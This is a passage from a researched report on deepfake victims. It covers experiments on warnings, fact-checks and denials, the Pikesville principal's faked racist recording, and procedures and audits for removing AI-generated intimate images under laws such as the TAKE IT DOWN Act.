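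In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to discredit the witness by describing her as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even combined with the warning, this removed only about half of the video's effect. It would also be a bad way to help in practice, because a real woman whose face appeared in such a fake accusation would be a victim too.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who are warned learn that the accusation is unreliable but not who was driving, so they fall back on the only answer they have. Forgetting the warning is a less likely explanation. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants remembered very accurately which statements came from videos labelled as deepfakes, more accurately than they remembered which came from videos labelled as real.

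### Specific and generic warnings

In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the generic warning reduced belief in Carter's guilt to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did, but it did not make participants more likely to think the video was fake. It also reduced belief in the authentic confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. A generic warning about deepfakes therefore seems to make people doubt videos in general without helping them identify the fakes.

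In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers showed people five videos and warned them that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent picked out the one fake, and nearly half wrongly marked more than one video as fake.

A statement about the particular video probably helps a victim more than a lesson on AI, but it may not persuade people by itself. Of the 52 people in the first Carter experiment who recognised the deepfake, 32 mentioned something about the video, such as a visual defect, and only 22 mentioned the warning. In the third experiment, 24 of 30 mentioned the video and six mentioned the warning. As visible defects disappear from deepfakes, viewers will have to rely more on what others tell them.

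### Whether a fact-check restores a reputation

Most victims can't warn people before they see the video. A victim may not hear about it until her manager has seen it, so she needs a correction that works on people who have already watched it.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants saw either a genuine speech or a deepfake of a well-known politician making extreme statements that contradicted the politician's usual views. Most participants found the deepfakes hard to believe, but their opinion of the politician still fell, with the largest drop among the politician's own supporters.

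Some participants then read a fact-check that rebutted the statements point by point. It made them even less likely to believe the video, but did not restore their opinion of the politician. General advice on spotting false news, given before the video, had almost no effect.

The damage had largely faded within a week in both countries, and time reduced it more than the fact-check did. However, participants had seen the video only once or twice, and among Americans a second viewing made the damage worse. The damage may therefore not fade for a victim whose harasser keeps posting.

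In another experiment, with 2,085 participants, fake videos that implied a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whether they were made with AI or simpler editing. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it.

The difference in content between the two studies may explain their conflicting results. If voters turn against a politician because they think she took a bribe, their reason disappears when they learn that she didn't. The Amsterdam videos may have worked more by association, linking a moderate politician with extreme statements that viewers never really believed were genuine. Neither study tested this explanation. It would be wrong to tell victims that corrections are useless or to promise them that proof of fabrication will restore their standing.

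### Whether people believe a denial

The victim often has no journalist or platform to support her and can only say that the video is fake. Most research on such denials concerns the liar's dividend, the advantage that guilty people gain by dismissing a real recording as a deepfake. It is still relevant to victims, because an audience that cannot check the recording hears the same denial from a victim as from a liar.

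In an early 2024 experiment reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), 182 German speakers watched a genuine video of an American politician slurring a speech, presented with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake, falsely attributed to the politician. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians used in the study scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called the video a deepfake, and about 3.0 when they apologised. Participants who read the denial were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

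The difference is large, but part of it may come from the apology, which confirmed the drunkenness. Only about a sixth of denial's advantage came from a stronger belief that the video was fake. The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it cannot show whether denying the video is better than saying nothing, which is the choice an innocent person usually faces.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) compared false denials with silence. They found that a denial increased support for a politician when the scandal was reported in text, but was largely ineffective when there was a video. In a further experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain in support. The video results are discouraging for innocent people, whose denials may also have little effect against footage. However, participants already knew some of the videos, and Grohmann and colleagues think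 this made those videos harder to deny.

The wording of a denial may matter too. In an experiment by Marquart, people found an authentic video less credible after someone called it misinformation or disinformation, and the effect lasted three days. They found the milder label, "misinformation", more believable than "disinformation", which implies an intention to deceive. This suggests that simply saying a video is false might work better than accusing enemies of planning it. But Schiff and colleagues found some indications that politicians could counter a video by blaming their opponents, so there is no firm basis for advising victims to choose one approach over the other.

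Growing knowledge of deepfakes could help innocent people by making "that video is fake" more plausible, but it could also tempt guilty people to say it. Suppose 20 people appear in incriminating videos, ten authentic and ten fabricated, and all ten innocent people say theirs are fake. If two of the guilty people also say so, ten of the 12 denials are true. If all ten guilty people do, only half are true, and a sensible listener should trust each denial less.

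We don't know which effect is stronger. The generic warnings in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment made people more willing to doubt a video, but the experiment didn't include a denial. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that such denials may lose credibility with repetition, but their participants read only one.

### Strangers, colleagues and friends

In all the experiments, participants judged strangers, fictional characters or politicians, usually within minutes of a single viewing. Unlike the participants who judged John Carter, Ruth's manager has worked with the person he is judging, so he may find the video out of character and believe her quickly. But in the Amsterdam study, the politicians' own supporters lost the most respect for them, so a manager's good opinion of Ruth may not protect her. He might also move her to a less visible job even if he believes her completely, because he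 has to consider what clients and other staff might think.

The experiments on warnings and denials mostly concerned confessions, accusations, political statements and drunkenness, where the main question is whether something happened. With sexual content, a colleague who accepts that a video is fake may still feel awkward around the woman in it. In *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, the philosopher Alex Fisher (2026) compares victims' distress at images they know to be fake with the fear people feel looking down from a tall building when they know they are safe. Onlookers' feelings might also persist after they learn an image is fake, but Fisher's argument is about victims, and none of these experiments tested whether it applies to colleagues.

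The experiments also did not compare different people who might vouch for a victim. The warning in the Carter experiments appeared to come from a social media platform, and Clark and Lewandowsky propose testing whether viewers would trust a fact-checker, the police or a government more. Spearing and colleagues propose adding an explanation of why someone made the deepfake or how experts detected it. For Ruth, that could mean a letter from a lawyer or the police telling her manager that her former partner fabricated the video and sent it to damage her.

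## Cases of fabricated speech and conduct: damage to reputation and attempts to repair it

No large study appears to have examined the people depicted in reputational deepfakes. Posetti and colleagues included some of them in their survey but counted them together with targets of sexual material. The other evidence is individual cases and tallies of known incidents, mostly from news reports and court filings.

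Journalists are the best-documented group. *Dealing with Deepfakes (2/3)* (2026), by the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF), identifies at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who were targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. Women were the targets in 74 per cent of these cases, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026). Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom* covers 58 incidents in Europe between 2022 and 2026. Seventeen used a journalist's identity to promote a scam, 16 had links to Russian disinformation, five were political attacks and only five were sexual. The number of sexual deepfakes is probably too low, because the database depends on journalists reporting incidents. Free Press Unlimited easily found websites with sexualised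 deepfakes of three Dutch journalists.

Individual cases show how events unfold, such as how long an employer took to respond, but not what usually happens. A shop assistant who changes jobs after colleagues share a fake recording of her will not appear in the news, nor will a teacher whose head teacher recognised a fake within an hour and dealt with it quietly. The cases that are reported may therefore be worse than average, but they may also involve people with more help than most.

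### The Pikesville recording

In January 2024, two teachers at Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, Maryland, received an email with a recording attached. The voice sounded like their principal, Eric Eiswert, insulting Black students and complaining about Jewish people in the community. The clip reached social media about half an hour later, and one version had nearly two million views within hours, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*.

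The school system immediately put Eiswert on paid leave. An activist with nearly a million followers demanded that he be fired but later conceded that the recording had fooled him, according to TAG24's *Fake Maryland school principal racist audio stokes AI alarm*. Angry callers overwhelmed the school's front desk, and staff felt unsafe. In one threat, someone told Eiswert the world would be better if he were "on the other side of dirt", according to Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) in *‘Life will never be the same’*. The school system arranged for police to guard his house.

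Eiswert told detectives on the first day that he had never made the remarks and believed someone had used AI. He suspected Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, whose contract he did not plan to renew. When a local reporter published the union's explanation that the clip was fake, many readers took it for an excuse and became angrier.

The recording was persuasive partly because it included staff names and school jargon that an outsider would not know. Alfie Malone, who lived nearby, looked up genuine recordings of Eiswert, thought the voices matched and shared the clip. Comparing the voices was sensible, but a cloned voice is designed to sound like the real one. Malone also told the BBC that the remarks felt true because they fitted his own experience of racism.

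| Time since 17 January 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Same day | Eiswert tells police that the recording is fake and names a suspect |
| Within 48 hours | His union gives the school system a forensic analysis, according to the union |
| Nearly two months | Two outside experts tell a newspaper that the recording is almost certainly AI-generated |
| About 14 weeks | Police announce that it is fake and arrest Darien |
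| Over five months | Eiswert starts work as principal of another school |
| Almost a year | Eiswert sues Darien, the school system and others |
| 15 months | A court sentences Darien to four months in jail |
| By late November 2025 | The parties settle the lawsuit |

### How experts and police showed that it was fake

Eiswert's union had evidence early, but it was weaker than some accounts suggest. WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system* describes an analysis "proving" the recording was fake. But the lawsuit, as quoted by K-12 Dive, says experts found it fraudulently compiled and "possibly entirely fabricated using AI tools". An employer could reasonably have wanted a second opinion, particularly as the first came from the union defending him.

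The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, obtained two more analyses of the clip in March 2024. Siwei Lyu, who runs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, tested it with five detection methods. Four classed it as AI-generated with 99 per cent certainty and one with 74 per cent. Lyu also noticed a flat tone and signs that someone had joined pieces together. The head of a commercial detection company found abrupt silences between phrases and concluded that someone had played the audio through a speaker and re-recorded it, probably to hide how it was made.

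Neither expert claimed to be completely certain, and Lyu thought a court would need other evidence. A score of 99 per cent does not mean there is a 99 per cent chance that a recording is fake. Suppose a detector catches 99 of every 100 fakes and wrongly flags one in every 100 authentic recordings. If people submit 1,000 recordings and only ten are fake, it will flag about ten of each, so about half of its alarms will be false. Agreement between several methods helps, but less than it seems to if they tend to make the same mistakes, as Lyu's five may, since three came from the same laboratory.

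Another expert for the police, Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated content and background noise added afterwards. The police had also linked Darien to the email account that sent the recording, which was evidence that did not depend on how the recording sounded. They could not unlock his phone for nine months. Detectives eventually found that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", paid for a subscription to a website and uploaded a private conversation he had recorded in Eiswert's office.

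Tracing the source can therefore matter as much as analysing the sound, and victims can help by preserving evidence before they ask a platform to remove anything. RSF recommends saving the entire file and taking screenshots that show the account name, date, time and exact web address. A public web archive can keep a dated copy after the original disappears. If the post is an advertisement, the payment for it may be traceable. RSF suggests that a trusted person collect the evidence so that the victim does not have to keep watching the fake.

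### The employer's response

A statement from an employer can reach the people whose opinion matters most to a victim, such as colleagues and clients. In Pikesville, the superintendent called the remarks "deeply disturbing" and said the school system had not verified the recording. Eiswert's lawyers alleged that the school system then refused for months to correct the record, even though it had the union's analysis, and cut him off from his email and colleagues. The school system declined to comment on the lawsuit, which was settled without a court ruling on these allegations.

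The school system could have said more without declaring the recording fake. Within a few days, it could have announced that Eiswert denied making the remarks, that an initial analysis had found signs of fabrication, and that leave was not a finding of guilt. These statements would have been true even if the recording had later proved authentic. The announcement might not have persuaded the angriest listeners, since corrections in experiments often repaired only part of the damage, but it would have given journalists and parents a reason to wait.

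RSF's *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* (2026) recommends that news organisations prepare for attacks by assigning one member of staff to monitor for fakes of their journalists and making sure managers know whom to contact at each platform. It also recommends that they train their lawyers and mark authentic recordings so that others can verify them. Most of this advice would also suit a school or hospital, but marking authentic recordings does little against a fake presented as a secret recording, because nobody would expect a secret recording to carry an official mark.

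### Jail, a settlement and lasting suspicion

In March 2024, a senior member of the American Bar Association's criminal justice section told The Banner that she could not think of any charge that would apply to whoever had made the recording. Prosecutors later charged Darien with theft, stalking, retaliating against a witness and disturbing school operations. Newsday reports that he accepted a plea deal on the last charge alone, a misdemeanour. He entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant acknowledges that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. The conviction did not cover the damage to Eiswert's reputation.

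Darien is now serving a much longer sentence, but it came from a separate case and doesn't show how severely courts punish deepfakes. In August 2026, he pleaded guilty to sexually exploiting a child, The Banner reports, and in November a federal judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

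Eiswert's complaint sought more than $75,000, according to Law&Crime's *'Refused to correct the record'*. It alleged defamation by Darien and by two teachers who had shared the recording, and negligence by the school system. The parties have not disclosed the terms of the settlement, so it is unclear whether Eiswert received money or an apology.

Eiswert has been principal of Sparrows Point Middle School since July 2024. KTVZ's *Former Pikesville High School Principal framed in racist AI recording* quotes the letter announcing the move. He kept his career, though his lawyers said the school system had reassigned him in breach of his contract. At Darien's sentencing in April 2025, he said he was "beginning to heal" but that the experience would never leave him. The judge said a "good section of the community" would always see Eiswert differently, whether or not he deserved it.

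The BBC's reporter had found people like that in Pikesville the previous August. One woman, still angry, spoke for several minutes as though the recording were authentic, until her husband reminded her that it was not. Malone said a friend of his had never heard that the clip was fake. News of the arrest might have corrected the friend's belief, but the woman needed something else, because she had already learned that the recording was fake.

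The recording also harmed someone whose voice it did not imitate. The speaker addressed a colleague by her first name, and listeners soon concluded that she was the school's assistant principal. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, which The Banner describes, she alleges that people called for her resignation and threatened her online. She moved to another job to avoid public attention, began seeing a therapist, installed security cameras at home and became afraid of anyone recording her voice. More than two years later, the top search results for her name still referred to the clip. She is seeking damages and a public apology from the school system and other defendants.

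### Politicians, journalists and false endorsements

Some fabrications are easier to disprove. During the 2025 Irish presidential election, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, the video spread widely and caused significant confusion. Connolly won, though the video may have lost her votes. Voters could check whether she was still a candidate, and the election confirmed that she was. Eiswert had no similar evidence, because no public record shows what a person has not said in private.

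The American senator Amy Klobuchar also had a way to reply that few victims have. In 2025, a deepfake showed her using vulgar language about a clothing advertisement featuring an actress. She answered with an opinion piece in *The New York Times* and called for a ban on deepfakes of political candidates, according to NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared*. Her article may also have told many readers about a video they had never seen. That risk matters more to someone whose fake has reached only 50 people.

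Fabricated speech is harder to rebut when it is mixed with authentic material. In 2026, the campaign of the Texas Republican Ken Paxton ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico delivered remarks based on his actual statements. The advertisement altered some of the wording, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). A blanket denial would be only partly true, so a useful correction has to show the original words beside the altered ones.

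False endorsements harm both the person impersonated and the people who believe them. The Swedish financial journalist Gabriel Mellqvist appeared in an AI-generated advertisement for an investment platform. Free Press Unlimited reports that about 500 people lost a total of roughly 500 million kronor (46 million euros) and that Mellqvist was frustrated at the damage to his reputation. Any correction came too late for those investors. Scams of this kind are the most common use of journalists' faces in deepfakes, according to RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* (2026). UN Women's *‘The goal is silence’* (2026) describes the case of the television journalist Davila, who has seen fakes of herself selling questionable health products and finance schemes, and fake videos of herself fighting with politicians, so exposing one advertisement would not have dealt with the rest.

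The law often responds more clearly to lost money than to a lost reputation. In November 2026, a federal judge sent a Florida man to prison for using AI to impersonate a popular streamer in a fake endorsement deal (Phillips, 2026, *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*). He had defrauded a cryptocurrency's creators of about $260,000.

Sometimes nobody is held to account for a fabrication, and a fact-check has little effect on people who gain from repeating it. In 2024, a manipulated video made the Serbian journalist Dinko Gruhonjić appear to speak approvingly of a war criminal. Established news outlets shared the video, and he received death threats. According to Free Press Unlimited, it was unclear who had made the video, and nationalist politicians continued to use it to accuse him of treason.

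### Why intimate-image remedies do not apply

The removal rule in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* covers only intimate images, so it would not have helped Eiswert. This limit has a practical reason, which is that sharing a nude image without consent is wrong whether the image is authentic or fabricated, so a platform can remove it without deciding which it is. But the public may have good reason to hear an authentic recording of a principal insulting his students, so the platform has to decide whether the recording is fake. A rule requiring removal whenever the speaker objects would help officials hide real misconduct. Blocking every copy could also remove news reports that play the clip to explain that it is false.

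Victims can still complain under a platform's rules against impersonation or manipulated media. An impersonation complaint suits a false advertisement or an account in the victim's name better than a supposed leak posted by someone else. YouTube now lets anyone use its tool to find deepfakes of themselves and request their removal, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. Politicians in the United Kingdom may also get help from the Electoral Commission. Before the May 2026 elections, it was setting up a unit to find political deepfakes, ask platforms to remove them and warn the candidates, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

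Search engines can connect a name with an accusation for years. People in the European Union can ask a search engine to stop showing inaccurate pages in results for their name, but American law has no general equivalent. Where removal is possible, it may make more sense to target pages that still present the accusation as true than to remove every result, because an article reporting that a recording was fake may be a victim's best defence when a new employer looks them up.

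### Defamation and rights over one's likeness

People can sue for defamation over false statements that damage their reputation, and a fabricated recording can count as such a statement. The victim usually has to identify someone to sue, which Gruhonjić could not easily have done. American politicians and other public figures must also prove that the defendant knew the material was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That standard might protect a person who shared a convincing fake in good faith. Eiswert's claims against the two teachers could have tested how far people are responsible for passing on a recording, but the settlement left this unresolved.

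Denmark is considering a law that takes a different approach. The draft would require a person's consent before anyone publicly shared a realistic digital imitation of them, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), victims could then use the EU's existing procedures for reporting illegal content to platforms. Caricature, satire and parody would generally remain lawful. The right would cover both reputational and sexualised deepfakes, and because it depends on consent, victims would not have to show that an imitation had damaged their reputation.

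Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the government introduced the bill only in October 2026, although Free Press Unlimited describes the change as already adopted. The European Commission had commented on an earlier draft in February, according to its IP Helpdesk (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped the law would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video without her consent.

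A law like this would have given Eiswert a clear basis for asking platforms to remove the recording, but he would still have had to convince them that it was an imitation. The law would probably have done little for the assistant principal, since nobody had copied her face or voice.

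## Getting images removed: procedures and measured results

A platform can remove Ruth's video without deciding whether it is fake, so she should have an easier time than Eric Eiswert did with the Pikesville recording. But she still has to find each copy, choose a type of request and wait for an answer. American law set no deadline for that answer until May 2026.

### A takedown step by step

Ruth starts by saving evidence, above all the exact web address, which the platform needs to find the post. WeLiveSecurity's *I've been deepfaked*, a 2026 guide from a computer security company, advises victims of non-sexual deepfakes not to contact the person who posted the material, who might respond by spreading it further. This advice seems just as sensible for victims of sexual deepfakes.

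She then chooses the grounds for her request. Large platforms generally prohibit sharing intimate images without consent, but their wording varies. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, went through the reporting process on seven services between February and May 2026. The policies of Reddit, TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explicitly covered AI-generated images. X's policy referred to images "taken or appear to be taken" without consent, which covers fabricated images less clearly.

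Copyright is another possible ground for removal. The person who takes a photograph normally owns the copyright, and the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) requires platforms to remove infringing copies promptly. If Ruth took the original photograph herself, she may be able to argue that the deepfake copies it. If her former partner took it, the copyright is probably his. A copyright request can also be dangerous, because it can reveal a woman's address to a violent partner she has moved to escape. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* that X's form asks for a full name and street address, which X passes to the person who posted the image.

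A request under a statute such as the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* does not depend on who took the photograph. According to Playboy's public notice, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, a valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the content, a good-faith statement that someone published it without consent, and contact details.

The platform then decides whether to remove the image. Meta treats an intimate image as non-consensual if the context is vengeful, if an independent source such as a police record confirms the lack of consent, or if the person depicted reports it. Google requires all of its conditions to be met, including that the victim is not currently earning money from the content. Harlan and colleagues found that most of the services keep a reported image visible while they check it.

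If the platform agrees with Ruth, it removes only that post, and she has to repeat the process wherever else the video appears. Searching for copies is distressing, and Harlan and colleagues warn that her searches and clicks may push the material higher in results and recommendations. An abusive partner who has installed spyware on her phone may also see what she is looking for.

She can also ask a search engine to drop the page from its results. The page stays online, but a future employer who searches for her name is less likely to find it. Helpline staff can make some of these requests for her.

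### How hash matching works and what it misses

Hash matching spares victims some of this repetition. The best-known example is StopNCII, a free service for adults. A victim selects an image on her own phone or computer, which calculates the fingerprint and sends only that to StopNCII. Participating companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit and X, can then look for matching images and block new uploads of them.

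In a simplified version of the method, software shrinks a picture to a grid of 64 squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, giving a string of 64 ones and zeros. If someone saves the picture at lower quality, the copy's string might differ in three places. A system that allows up to ten differences would match it to the original. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 places, because about half of the squares would agree by chance.

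A new deepfake of the same woman in a different pose will not match the first, because the fingerprint records a pattern of light and dark rather than her identity. The perpetrator can therefore get around a block by generating another image. Qiwei and colleagues point out that even an edited copy of the first image may escape detection. Cropping or mirroring it, for example, moves light and dark areas to different squares. A system with a higher tolerance would catch more edited copies but would also block more innocent pictures.

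Facial recognition could find new images of the same person, but platforms would have to store victims' biometric data and scan everyone else's photographs.

Hash matching also requires a copy of the deepfake, so a victim who has received only a threat, or has heard about an image but never seen it, has nothing to submit. She could submit the ordinary photograph she thinks the perpetrator used, but the system would look for copies of that photograph rather than the deepfake.

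### The American 48-hour rule

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* gave platforms a year to prepare, and its removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host material from their users, and to services that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Platforms must also remove copies, but only "known identical" ones, so a cropped version may need a separate request.

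The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. In May 2026, its chair wrote to the heads of twelve companies to remind them of this duty. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to report a platform that has not acted after 48 hours. The FTC describes reporting as a way to keep platforms accountable and does not promise to get a particular image removed.

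Outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether platforms comply. According to Harlan and colleagues, the Act does not require platforms to include these images in their transparency reports, so a company does not have to reveal how many requests it received or how many it met on time.

The Act's critics include the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims and objects that the law has no safeguards against false complaints. The law also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so people whose lawful posts are removed may have no remedy. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, called the result "shoot first, ask questions never" in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. A platform risks a substantial fine for failing to remove an image when required, but very little for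 removing a lawful one.

Pfefferkorn fears that people will use the law against transgender people, sex workers who post consensual material, and political speech that the government dislikes. President Trump had already told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with X facing few consequences because of its closeness to the administration.

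Harlan and colleagues favour removing images quickly and letting posters appeal. They argue that leaving a genuine abuse image online does far more harm than temporarily hiding a lawful one. Their argument is strong when only the poster would miss the image, but weaker when a sex worker depends on her posts for income, particularly if a hostile group reports all of them on the same day. The Act does not require platforms to offer a standard appeal, so whether lawful images are restored depends largely on each platform's willingness to do so. Platforms also don't have to publish counts of appeals and restored posts, which would show how often they remove the wrong images under the Act.

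### Rules in the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union

The United Kingdom has adopted the same 48-hour limit. Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, a victim can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, without approaching the platform first. The regulator can then send a removal notice to the platform, the hosting company or the person who posted the image. The law covers altered images as well as authentic ones.

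The European Union has no fixed deadline for removing images, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Digital Services Act places the strictest duties on very large platforms and search engines, but much of the abuse is on small sites, often outside the EU. EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure, but they have to use it separately for each web address.

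| Place | Deadline for removal | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 48 hours | A valid request to the platform |
| United Kingdom | 48 hours | A report to the platform |
| Australia | 24 hours, unless the regulator allows longer | A notice from the eSafety Commissioner |
| European Union | None fixed | Not applicable |

The Australian deadline looks the shortest, but it starts only when the regulator issues a notice, so a victim must also wait for the regulator to assess her complaint. In return, an official with legal powers deals with the platform on her behalf.

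Report Remove, the British service for under-18s, led to action on 62 per cent of reports in 2025. The remaining reports include images below its legal threshold, so they are not necessarily cases where platforms refused removal.

### Tests of the reporting procedures

Qiwei and colleagues carried out the best-known test in 2024, before US law required platforms to remove such images. They used AI to create nude images of five invented women, then used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They reported half the posts as copyright infringement and half under X's policy on non-consensual nudity, then monitored them for 21 days.

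| | Copyright request | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | No removals |
| Accounts temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The messages in the two kinds of report were similar, but only the copyright reports were backed by a federal law. Qiwei and colleagues did not recommend copyright as a solution; they concluded that intimate images needed their own law with the same force. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the DMCA works poorly for these images because it is meant to protect copyright holders.

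The contrast is too large to be chance, but the 25 removals may represent only about five decisions, because X removed all the images of each invented woman within minutes of one another. X also requested official identification on the nudity form but not on the copyright form, which may have contributed to the difference. The posts received about eight views each, and the accounts that reported them were new and had no profile photographs. X might have responded differently to a widely shared image or an established user. Each copyright report also included a statement that the woman owned the photograph, which many real deepfake victims could not truthfully say.

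The researchers also found in preliminary tests that reporting one image did not remove duplicates, even when the same account had posted them. A victim whose image appeared in 30 posts would have had to report all 30.

The audit shows how X behaved in 2024, so it doesn't show whether X obeys the current law. It is easy to mistake for newer evidence because the paper was scheduled to appear in conference proceedings in October 2026, five months after the American duty took effect, according to the University of Michigan's School of Information (UMSI), which announced the findings.

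Later checks have examined the procedures but not the results. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reviewed 16 platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline, it had found some way to report a sexualised deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some were hard to find. Bluesky put the option under "Adult content" and also required an account, which a victim may not have. A review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid services could push the free forms down in search results.

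Neither Indicator nor Harlan and colleagues posted test images, so they could not measure how often a request leads to removal within 48 hours. No published audit appears to have measured this since the duty took effect. Researchers could repeat the 2024 design on several platforms, with requests under the Act as a third group. They could also include a few edited duplicates to see whether platforms find them.

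In interviews for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), victims of image-based sexual abuse described reporting as hostile and opaque. One participant went through the same removal four to six times, and a photograph sometimes disappeared for a day before it came back. The researchers use the idea of institutional betrayal, a form of secondary victimisation in which an organisation that people depend on adds to the harm. The interviews cover abuse with authentic images as well as deepfakes.

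### Sites that ignore requests

A deadline helps little if a site's operator is anonymous, is based abroad or profits from the abuse. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one site that does not comply with copyright requests or requests under the American Act, and another that generally does. A victim cannot easily tell in advance whether a site will comply, and she has to give her contact details to find out.

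Companies that provide services to sites with sexualised deepfakes may have more power over them than victims do. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined 400 web addresses between 5 February and 19 March 2026 and found 88 such sites. Of these, 38 specialised in sexualised deepfakes, and most of those held thousands of files. Cole (2026) reports in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* that the main providers to the 88 sites were Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton, whose services included hosting, domain registration, advertising and email.

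Cloudflare accounted for 33 of the 43 hosting services researchers identified among the specialised sites, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). A company like this could disrupt access to thousands of images at once by refusing to serve a site, though the operator might move to another provider. The companies' terms already prohibit illegal use. Google replied that it could not investigate without a list of the sites, and WordPress said anyone can install its free software without its involvement. Farid pointed out that a related company, WordPress.com, does host websites.

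The researchers found 34 of the 38 specialised sites within the first two pages of Google results. But their searches included words from the sites' names and full addresses, so this does not show what appears when someone searches for a victim. They also chose sites with recognisable celebrities, because it was easier to judge whether those images were fake. Their results may not apply to the smaller sites and private groups where images of someone like Ruth are more likely to circulate.

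Authorities can also seize a site's domain. In June 2026, the US government seized two domains in what prosecutors called the first such action under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. French police also arrested an alleged administrator. In September, the Manhattan District Attorney took down 12 more sites, which hosted videos of about 1,200 people (Bradbury, 2026, *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*).

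A seizure helps victims who never filed a request, including those who did not know the images existed. But it works by redirecting a web address, so it does not delete copies users have saved, and an operator who remains free can try to reopen the site elsewhere.

### Traces in search engines after a seizure

Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, tested what remains in search engines after a seizure. In July 2026, he searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU on 160 websites known for sexualised deepfakes, leaked celebrity images or covert photographs. He found results for 138 women and nine men, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. As a check, he searched for 100 invented names. Only seven returned results, and those names belonged to real adult performers.

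Shultz's figure of 138 women covers people "depicted in or associated with" deepfakes, and only 38 politicians had live images, according to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026). Many of the others appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside a link to a tool that generates nudes. A rule about removing intimate images does little to help them, because a gateway page may contain none. A complaint under data protection law might suit them better, though somebody would have to find the page's operator.

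More than a month after the authorities seized one site, Shultz found 47 records from it in Google's index. He queried the index through a programming interface, and Tech Times UK notes that the records did not appear in an ordinary Google search. The content was no longer on the seized site. A prospective employer would therefore probably not have come across these records, although Shultz calls them "discoverable" using Google in his summary.

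Shultz and colleagues repeated the exercise in late September for all 720 members of the European Parliament, using 200 websites. They found 50 members, 46 of them women. Eight, all women, had live manipulated images, and 22 appeared on gateway pages. Results from sites that authorities had already seized remained for 26 members, including ten with results from a site seized almost four months earlier.

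Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a domain as soon as authorities seize it. This seems a sensible use of the search engines' effort, because one instruction could replace thousands of individual requests and would not cut off access to lawful content, since none is left at the address.

### Grok, where the platform also made the images

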